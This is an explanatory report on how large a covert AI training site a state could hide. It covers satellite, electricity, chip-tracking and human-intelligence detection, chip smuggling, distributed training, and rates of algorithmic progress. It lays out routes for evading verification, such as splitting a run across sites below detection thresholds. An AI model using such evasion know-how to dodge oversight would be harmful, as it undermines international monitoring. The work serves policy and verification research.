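# Covert AI training sites, pre-emptive action between states, and how long a national lead in AI can last

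## What are a covert training site, recursive self-improvement and a national lead?

A covert training site is a facility that trains or improves artificial intelligence (AI) systems and whose existence or real use a state hides from other states. Such sites cause concern because AI systems already do part of the work that produces their successors, and a state that let this process run far enough might outgrow its rivals within months. If its rivals could not find the site, they would have to choose between attacking, waiting and negotiating without knowing what they faced. The seriousness of this risk depends on how much computing such a project needs, how visible the computing is, and how long a country that is ahead in AI stays ahead.

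### Chips, power and buildings

To train an AI model, computers process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total used to train a model is its training compute. Training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took around 500 trillion trillion FLOP. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same calculations. Developers also need compute for experiments before a training run and for running the finished model.

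They finish the work in months by using many thousands of specialised chips at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines by the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Grok 4's training used about 100,000 of them. The chips sit in racks. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so rows of chillers and cooling towers surround a large AI data centre to remove it.

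*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that about 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 10 megawatts and fit into some 2,000 square metres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia whose first building held 19,000 H100-equivalents and had 42 megawatts of power for its computers. By August 2026, three buildings there held 81,000, with 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity on Epoch AI's list, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since Huawei's chips at Horinger need more than twice as much power per H100-equivalent as the hardware at Colossus 2.

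The size that counts as "large" also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the biggest sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Horinger would have come close to the record two years ago, but it now has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

### What a state can hide

A state can hide a training site, chips, or what a known site is running. Only a hidden site requires a secret building. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the policing of an AI agreement in much the same way. Inspectors would have to find undeclared computing capacity, keep newly made chips from going unrecorded, and prevent misuse of the facilities they already monitor.

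Hiding a site means hiding its power supply, cooling and builders. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could do this at the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), because satellites can pick out the cooling equipment and thousands of people take part in construction. For that reason, it considers the usual comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading. A site can be missing from public lists without being covert. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch's catalogue, which aimed to include only large and visible facilities, covered only 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies presumably know about many of the other facilities.

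Chips can go untracked even when no one has built a secret site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. Ownership can be as hard to trace as location. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners with possible Chinese ties behind Megaspeed, a company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. None of this is evidence of a covert training project, and the smuggled chips may well be in ordinary commercial data centres, but an observer who doesn't know where they went can't rule out a hidden site.

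A data centre's use can also be hidden. Rivals may have photographed the site and counted its chips and still not know what it computes. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the owners, not the users. One facility can also run many jobs in parallel or serve several customers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable into and out of a cluster to stop anyone from secretly removing the results of undeclared work. The devices would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic so that an auditor could later demand the data behind it.

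A covert training site can also be hidden inside a data centre that the state has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows nuclear inspectors' practice of checking a building against its design, to find a secret room full of chips.

Hidden uses of AI deserve at least as much attention as hidden training sites. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that companies could automate much of their research this way without outsiders seeing it. Recursive self-improvement, the process that rivals fear most, could therefore begin at a site that is plainly visible in satellite images.

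### Recursive self-improvement

That process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to an AI that rewrites its own files and to an AI that builds a new system. The second case looks much more like what companies do today.

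Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, break the loop into two steps. Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds still better systems. They concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, data and code, because developers can use a software improvement almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. This matters for a hidden site because a loop that runs on software alone needs no new chip factory and, in principle, no new deliveries.

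Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If the best current estimates of that balance held, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. Both conditions are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they leave open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold the process back.

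AI research and development is already partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements, which show that the share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that people now consider the full loop a real possibility, although the science of analysing such machines has hardly moved. The specialists interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about timing, risk and whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all, even though many decision makers already treat AI self-improvement as a red line. That line would be hard to police because automation comes by degrees. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence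 (ASI), Delaney calls the threshold fuzzy and continuous.

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Scholars of war distinguish pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an enemy attack that seems imminent, from preventive ones. In a preventive attack, the enemy is not about to strike, but the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and prefers to act now. The Cold War examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) are preventive in this sense. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the rise of the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

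By this standard nearly any attack on an AI project would be preventive, since training a model in a data centre is not a sign of an imminent attack. Writers on AI use the two words loosely. Chan and colleagues write of "preemptive action", while Hendrycks and colleagues include "preventive sabotage" in their proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the loose sense, pre-emptive action covers any sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The stricter distinction still matters because a claim of self-defence is much weaker when no attack is imminent. Recursive self-improvement would make the distinction somewhat harder to apply. If a year's progress took five weeks, leaders might have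 as little time to decide as they would before an expected attack, even though the danger was being outclassed later.

### A lead in time and a gap in capability

A national lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leading country's current capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which does little harm when progress is steady. When the pace of progress changes, one can grow while the other shrinks.

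Capability has no natural unit, so this example defines one unit as a year's progress at today's pace. The follower is one unit behind and both countries gain one unit a year, so the lead is twelve months. The leader then automates its research and starts gaining ten units a year. Two months later the follower does the same.

| Moment | Leader's pace (units a year) | Follower's pace (units a year) | Capability gap (units) | Lead in time |
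|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| Two months after the leader speeds up | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 30 months |
| As soon as the follower speeds up too | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 months |

The lead in time is the gap divided by the follower's pace. Between the first row and the last, this lead shrinks from twelve months to three, even though the gap grows two and a half times. The follower has the most to fear in the middle row, because it does not yet know whether it will ever speed up.

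The balance of power depends on the gap in capability, and a six-month lead can mean a slight gap or an overwhelming one. Delaney stresses that there is no finishing line at which arriving a week early brings supremacy, and that a country whose systems stay nearly as good as its rival's is unlikely to lose its place in the world. He worries, however, that a small initial lead might widen quickly once one side automates its research. The lead in time matters for deciding how long the leader could stop to test its systems before the follower caught up.

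### Why the United States and China

Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, largely because of how AI chips are distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), measured the performance of large AI clusters instead and put the US share at 75% and China's at 15%. No other country is close to either of them in developing advanced AI.

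Electricity needs support the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but a quarter of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

Delaney's two-country picture makes some important simplifications. It has the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, though he adds that the same logic would apply to any pair of rivals. Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. He also treats each country as one decision maker, which fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions.

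### The two roles of algorithmic progress

A model's capability depends on its developer's methods as well as on chips. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and researchers state it as a factor per year. At a factor of three a year, a model that needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two. To compare a developer that has many chips with one that has better methods, researchers multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

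Algorithmic progress matters first because it shrinks the site a project needs. If a project needed 90,000 H100-equivalents today and its needs fell threefold a year, it would need only 10,000 after two years, and one building drawing about 10 megawatts could replace a campus drawing about 90. (Measured rates vary widely, and the threefold rate is only for easy arithmetic.) Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so the power a project needs falls faster than the number of calculations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement limiting compute would have to keep lowering its limit, and that inspectors would have to look for ever smaller buildings.

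It also sets how fast a follower catches up. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's result without adding chips after about two years if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, or after one year if it falls by a factor of ten. By then, the leader will have used its own better methods and larger stock of chips to go further.

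Both effects depend on who knows the methods. Published research helps everyone, including hidden projects. If the leading developers kept their discoveries to themselves, a follower or a secret team would have to steal or rediscover them, and a secret team would have far fewer chips for experiments.

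## How large a training site could a state hide?

Public evidence cannot rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Observers would probably find a site of 10,000 if its owner made no effort to hide it, and even a state that tried hard would have trouble hiding 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten reached these figures by examining how each kind of evidence weakens as a site gets smaller. Both figures are uncertain, because the lower one depends on a single test and the upper one is a judgement about deliberate concealment, which they list as a gap in their work.

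### Cooling plant

Satellite photographs show only the outside of a building, and the most telling feature outside an AI data centre is its cooling plant. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts of heat. That takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The AI site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so it would have the cooling plant of a much larger building.

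At a tenth of that size the mismatch disappears, because the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. At a hundredth, the site fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have. Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size of site | Visible cooling | Customers with similar electricity use |
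|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Factories, cryptocurrency mines, large ordinary data centres |
| 1,000 (about 1 megawatt) | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 (about 100 kilowatts) | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

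The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could be well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program misidentified an ordinary building as a data centre. They accept that one study can show that detection is possible at this size, but not at what size it becomes impossible.

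Searching a whole country would be harder than passing this test. As an invented example, suppose analysts had a million buildings to check, 200 of them were data centres above 10 megawatts, and the program wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The analysts would have about 10,000 false alarms to work through, or fifty for every large data centre. Most of those data centres would have nothing to do with AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that other kinds of computing used more than 80% of data centres' electricity. That share has probably fallen since, but satellite images still can't show which chips are inside a building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat the images as a first filter and want other evidence to back them up.

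### Construction and public maps

A large data centre is easiest to study by satellite before it has a roof. Most take 18 to 30 months to build, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and images taken during construction can show the foundations and even the likely arrangement of the racks. The report follows a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

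The analyst knew where to look because Khazna had announced the project. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units on the land. Someone without a tip would have had little reason to suspect a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images useful for tracking construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It also limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack a clear visual pattern.

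This is a more pessimistic view than Koopmanschap and Barten's, whose threshold is at most a fifth as large. Part of the difference comes from the observers each has in mind. The Federation writes about researchers who depend on commercial images, and old images are much easier for them to get than new ones. A government with its own satellites can photograph the same place repeatedly, but it also has to decide which places are worth photographing.

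Public maps also depend on tips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers study a data centre once they know about it, mostly with satellite images, permits and company statements. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that some data centres are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. These are mostly commercial sites in an open society, and their owners have no particular reason to deceive anyone. A secret government project would presumably leave fewer public records.

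Measurements are rough even for publicly known sites. Estimates of the capacity of xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis, based on its visible cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) puts the computing capacity of a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

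### Electricity use

AI chips running day and night draw a high, steady load, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. At the largest sites, an observer can notice this load without a meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, compares the power demand of hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. It also points out that public satellite images already show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power.

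A utility can still easily see a 10-megawatt load, but many other facilities draw as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. American officials have also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Factories and hospital campuses can draw similar amounts. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres alone.

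Scher and Thiergart are more sceptical about using power consumption to find secret sites. They calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and judge this too small to be useful for detection. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size "if they have the chips to begin with".

Electricity records are more useful when combined with overhead images, because the two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusually large electricity bill. However, the utility holds the billing records, so a foreign observer would need its cooperation to see them.

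### Counting chips

A secret site of any size needs chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced chips infeasible today. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that inspectors would have to watch, compared with hundreds or thousands of medium and large data centres, so they recommend tracking chips first.

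*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, and proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors.

Public researchers have done part of this accounting without those records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

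The bound depends on the assumption that chips with a known owner are not in a hidden site. That assumption could be wrong, because we can know that a company owns 50,000 chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres places only about 3 million H100-equivalents in particular buildings, far fewer than the number whose owner is known. The bound may also overstate the size of a hidden site, because a million chips without a known owner are much more likely to be spread across many small businesses and universities than held in a single secret cluster.

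Smuggling widens the gap where it matters most, in a country whose purchases other governments are trying to limit. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says that chips still get around American export controls through resale by companies outside China and through opaque vendor networks. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock, but the way it was calculated shows how little anyone knows about the real number.

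Epoch AI's researchers estimated in two ways how many chips had been smuggled into China. For the first estimate, they collected indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. The allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most remain unproven in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. The researchers discounted the total for these doubts, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They had no direct evidence of the share detected, so they used tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides, taking 25% as their middle value and allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave about 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle, added an allowance for deals without a middleman, and got about 700,000. They then combined the two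 estimates, giving more weight to the first.

Other estimates are similar but add little independent support. The think tank Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Its estimate for 2024 as a whole was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later started from the CNAS figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also took the structure of its grey-market calculation from CNAS.

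Customs statistics are separate evidence that chip smuggling into China is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The statistics don't show where the servers went after they crossed the border.

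The width of Epoch AI's range matters more than its middle for judging whether a state could hide a site. The two ends are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart, enough for 130 sites of 10,000 each. Epoch AI also estimates that the servers that employees of the manufacturer Supermicro allegedly diverted amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a single case could supply a site larger than 10,000. Chip accounting can therefore put an upper limit on the computing power a secret programme might have, but it can't rule out a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need only 0.05% of the world's stock.

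If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, no more chips could reach a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would then have to search for existing chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would still be subject to all the uncertainty about chips sold before tracking started.

### People who talk and intelligence services

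Every secret site also needs people to build it, run it and use the results. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violator who defeats one still has to face the others. Three layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. These technical layers are most useful where inspectors already know about the chips. To find an undeclared site, verifiers would have to rely on the other three layers, which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust, so they treat them as a supplement to the six layers.

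They say it is unclear how well any of the three human layers would work. Whether a whistleblower comes forward depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Whether interviews work depends on whether those people can lie convincingly. Both methods get weaker as the site shrinks, since a small facility employs fewer people and attracts less attention.

Intelligence services can combine such human sources with intercepted messages, stolen documents and better images than those sold commercially. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the true lower limit of detection depends on how well the services do this, and that public information gives little basis for estimating it. Some specialised methods look weaker than one might expect. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, so it leaves at best a faint signal outside. Instruments that pick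 up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a country.

Outsiders can't tell whether the intelligence services have made a serious attempt. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing capacity, and offers its own in case it does not. Baker and colleagues list open research problems for their technical layers but not for the human ones, partly because their work is unclassified. The public thresholds are best read as what researchers can defend with open sources. The services may do considerably better, but outsiders can't tell how much better.

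### What a rival can find without permission

Of the methods described so far, a rival can count on only satellites and its own intelligence services. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side. A flight over Memphis in 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines at the Colossus site, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. But a foreign state can close its airspace, and the states most able to run a large secret site are also well placed to do so. Getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility, interviews require access to staff who are free to speak, and sales records require help from manufacturers. The United States and its allies have an advantage in getting sales records because most of the supply chain runs through their territory.

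An agreement could let inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think that governments could start such inspections immediately if they allowed access. They also discuss verifying a chip's location by having it reply to signals from several servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. This would spare governments some intrusive visits, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies each chip, and current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent that.

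Neither measure finds a site that no one has declared or suspected. Inspectors can confirm that a building holds the 20,000 chips its owner claims without learning anything about another building 500 kilometres away. Many proposed agreements therefore include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a site that the other has not declared. That party would still need a satellite image, a discrepancy in sales records or a human source to direct it to the site.

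Evidence that a rival gathers alone is also harder for third parties to check, as Baker and colleagues note. An intelligence service may be convinced that it has found a hidden site but be unable to show its proof without exposing the source, so other governments have to decide whether to trust its word.

### Training spread over several sites

All the thresholds so far are for a training run at one site. Developers can instead divide a run among data centres in different places, which exchange results during training. Google has trained its Gemini models this way, using fast connections between its own facilities, and researchers have been reducing how much data the sites need to exchange.

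Scher and Thiergart consider a training run split across twenty data centres of 5,000 chips each. A single site with all 100,000 chips would be large and probably detectable. Each of the twenty would need about 6 megawatts, which is below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect sites reliably. Splitting the run would make it less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford, say, 30% more. Writing in November 2024, they were unsure how far this kind of training would develop, but they expected it to work well enough at large scale that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

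Others have since treated this as a serious weakness in verification. Baker and colleagues say an agreement must rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. The treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that wants to halt superintelligence development, would make owners register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold far below anything a satellite could find. Yet MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that even this proposal gave too little attention to training spread across clusters below that threshold.

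Dividing the project also creates risks to secrecy. Twenty sites need twenty sets of staff and equipment, and each site could be discovered. If each had a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the rest, a rival would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The rival would then know that something was going on, though perhaps not that nineteen more sites existed. The project would also still need 100,000 chips. Spreading them out makes each building harder to recognise but does not explain the chips' absence from the sales records, which is the strongest reason to track chips as well as buildings.

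### Compared with today's largest sites

A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 9% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and one of 10,000 would have less than 1%. Epoch AI expects two data centres now under construction, Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater, to have the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete, fifty times the upper end of the range a state could hide. However, xAI needed only about 100,000 H100-equivalents to train Grok 4. A site of 10,000 would take ten times as long to do the same run with the same methods, if it used its chips equally well.

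The amount of computing a state could hide will also grow, because a site's cooling equipment depends on how much power it uses, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. With the Huawei chips at Horinger, 10 megawatts of electricity for computing supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents. At Google's Omaha site, it supports about 8,400 today and would support nearly 23,000 in the third quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's projection. A site just small enough to escape notice could therefore hold almost three times as much computing in two years. At its recent pace, the record for the largest site would grow about elevenfold over the same period.

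## How fast does the computing power needed for a given capability fall?

The compute needed to match an existing AI capability probably falls about tenfold a year. This is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the published estimates. His 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold, and he warns that his answer might change from one day to the next. At a tenfold rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, about the most a state could hope to hide, would need 10,000 a year from now. A state that waited would still be behind, because the leading developers would have spent the year building more capable systems.

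### Catching up and pushing ahead

Catch-up progress can be measured from models' release dates, test scores and training compute.

Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because leaders improve their methods and add chips at the same time. We would need to know how much better the leader's next model would be with improved methods but no additional chips. To separate the two effects, researchers estimate how well the old methods would have done with more compute, usually by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way.

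*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, gives several reasons why catch-up and frontier progress can differ a lot in speed. A follower, unlike the leader, can train on text written by a stronger model, knows that the goal is achievable, and may have learned how the leader reached it. However, frontier progress could be faster if extra chips bring ever smaller gains at the frontier, since even a modest improvement in methods would then match the gain from an enormous amount of extra compute.

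### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

An early study by Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Such results depend heavily on the chosen level of performance, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Better methods appear to matter little at an easy level, which early models could reach with a little more compute, and to explain nearly everything at a hard level, which early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach.

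Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They took a formula that predicts a language model's errors from its size and the amount of text it trains on, and let both count for more each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, developers needed half as much compute for the same performance after every 8.4 months, a fall of a little under 3x a year. The 95% confidence interval for this halving time ran from 4.5 months to 14.3. A recalculation with newer data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

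The 3x figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training, which now matters much more. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this false assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low. Ho concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his paper found.

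Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta had trained the different sizes within each family in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

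The result is very sensitive to k. The three Llama families give 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. Only twelve models determine k. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods at each date, instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

Scher measured catch-up progress directly. He tracked how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of twelve levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x. The compute requirement halves every 2.9 months at the median rate and every 2 months at the weighted average.

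The rates for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The highest was measured starting from Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. A commenter objected that the results depended on Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 60x to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew that claim but still preferred the median, because one extreme value can't move it far. That seems right, and it makes 16x a better summary of these data than 60x.

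Scher expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of about 20 over the coming year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. His numbers and the critic's were much closer than their argument suggested. When each forecast how much less compute a particular score would need by September 2026, Scher's central estimate was a twentyfold fall and the critic's was about thirteenfold.

Studies disagree partly because some report averages and others report records. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on the MMLU-Pro test by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year. But the least compute any major developer used to reach one low score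 fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even if these falls took the whole two and a half years, they come to about 5x and 36x a year.

Records show what the best-run projects can do, but they are also the most sensitive to errors, because one model with too low a compute estimate can set a false record. Scher got rates as high as 200x before he corrected several such errors. Not every secret team could match the records, either. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and that efficiency varies about 40-fold even among one company's models.

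### Help from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of the compute needed to train the original. Studies normally count only the small model's training, so this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency even though the large model had to be trained first.

Distillation can't explain all the measured progress. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and still found progress of 6x a year, although they may have missed some because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Scher includes distilled models, since a follower would use any help it could get.

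A small hidden site benefits from this help only if it has a stronger model to learn from. A state could use a published model, or one it had trained openly at a larger site. Leading developers could slow a foreign project by restricting access to their systems. The technique also can't take the site beyond what larger models already do, so it makes it easier to catch up with the leader but not to overtake it.

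### Better scores and better data

Newer models have often trained on material that resembles the tests, so their scores can overstate their ability. A higher score may come from more practice at the kind of task in the test (*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, 2026). Some models have seen the tests themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that several models could reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers without being shown either.

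If test practice made each year's models appear to have used twice their real training compute, a measured rate of 10x would really be 5x. Nobody knows how large the effect is. Epoch AI expects it to be fairly small, because models carry over some of what they learn to unfamiliar tasks. A state that relied on the published rates could still find that its small model matched an older system's scores but was less useful.

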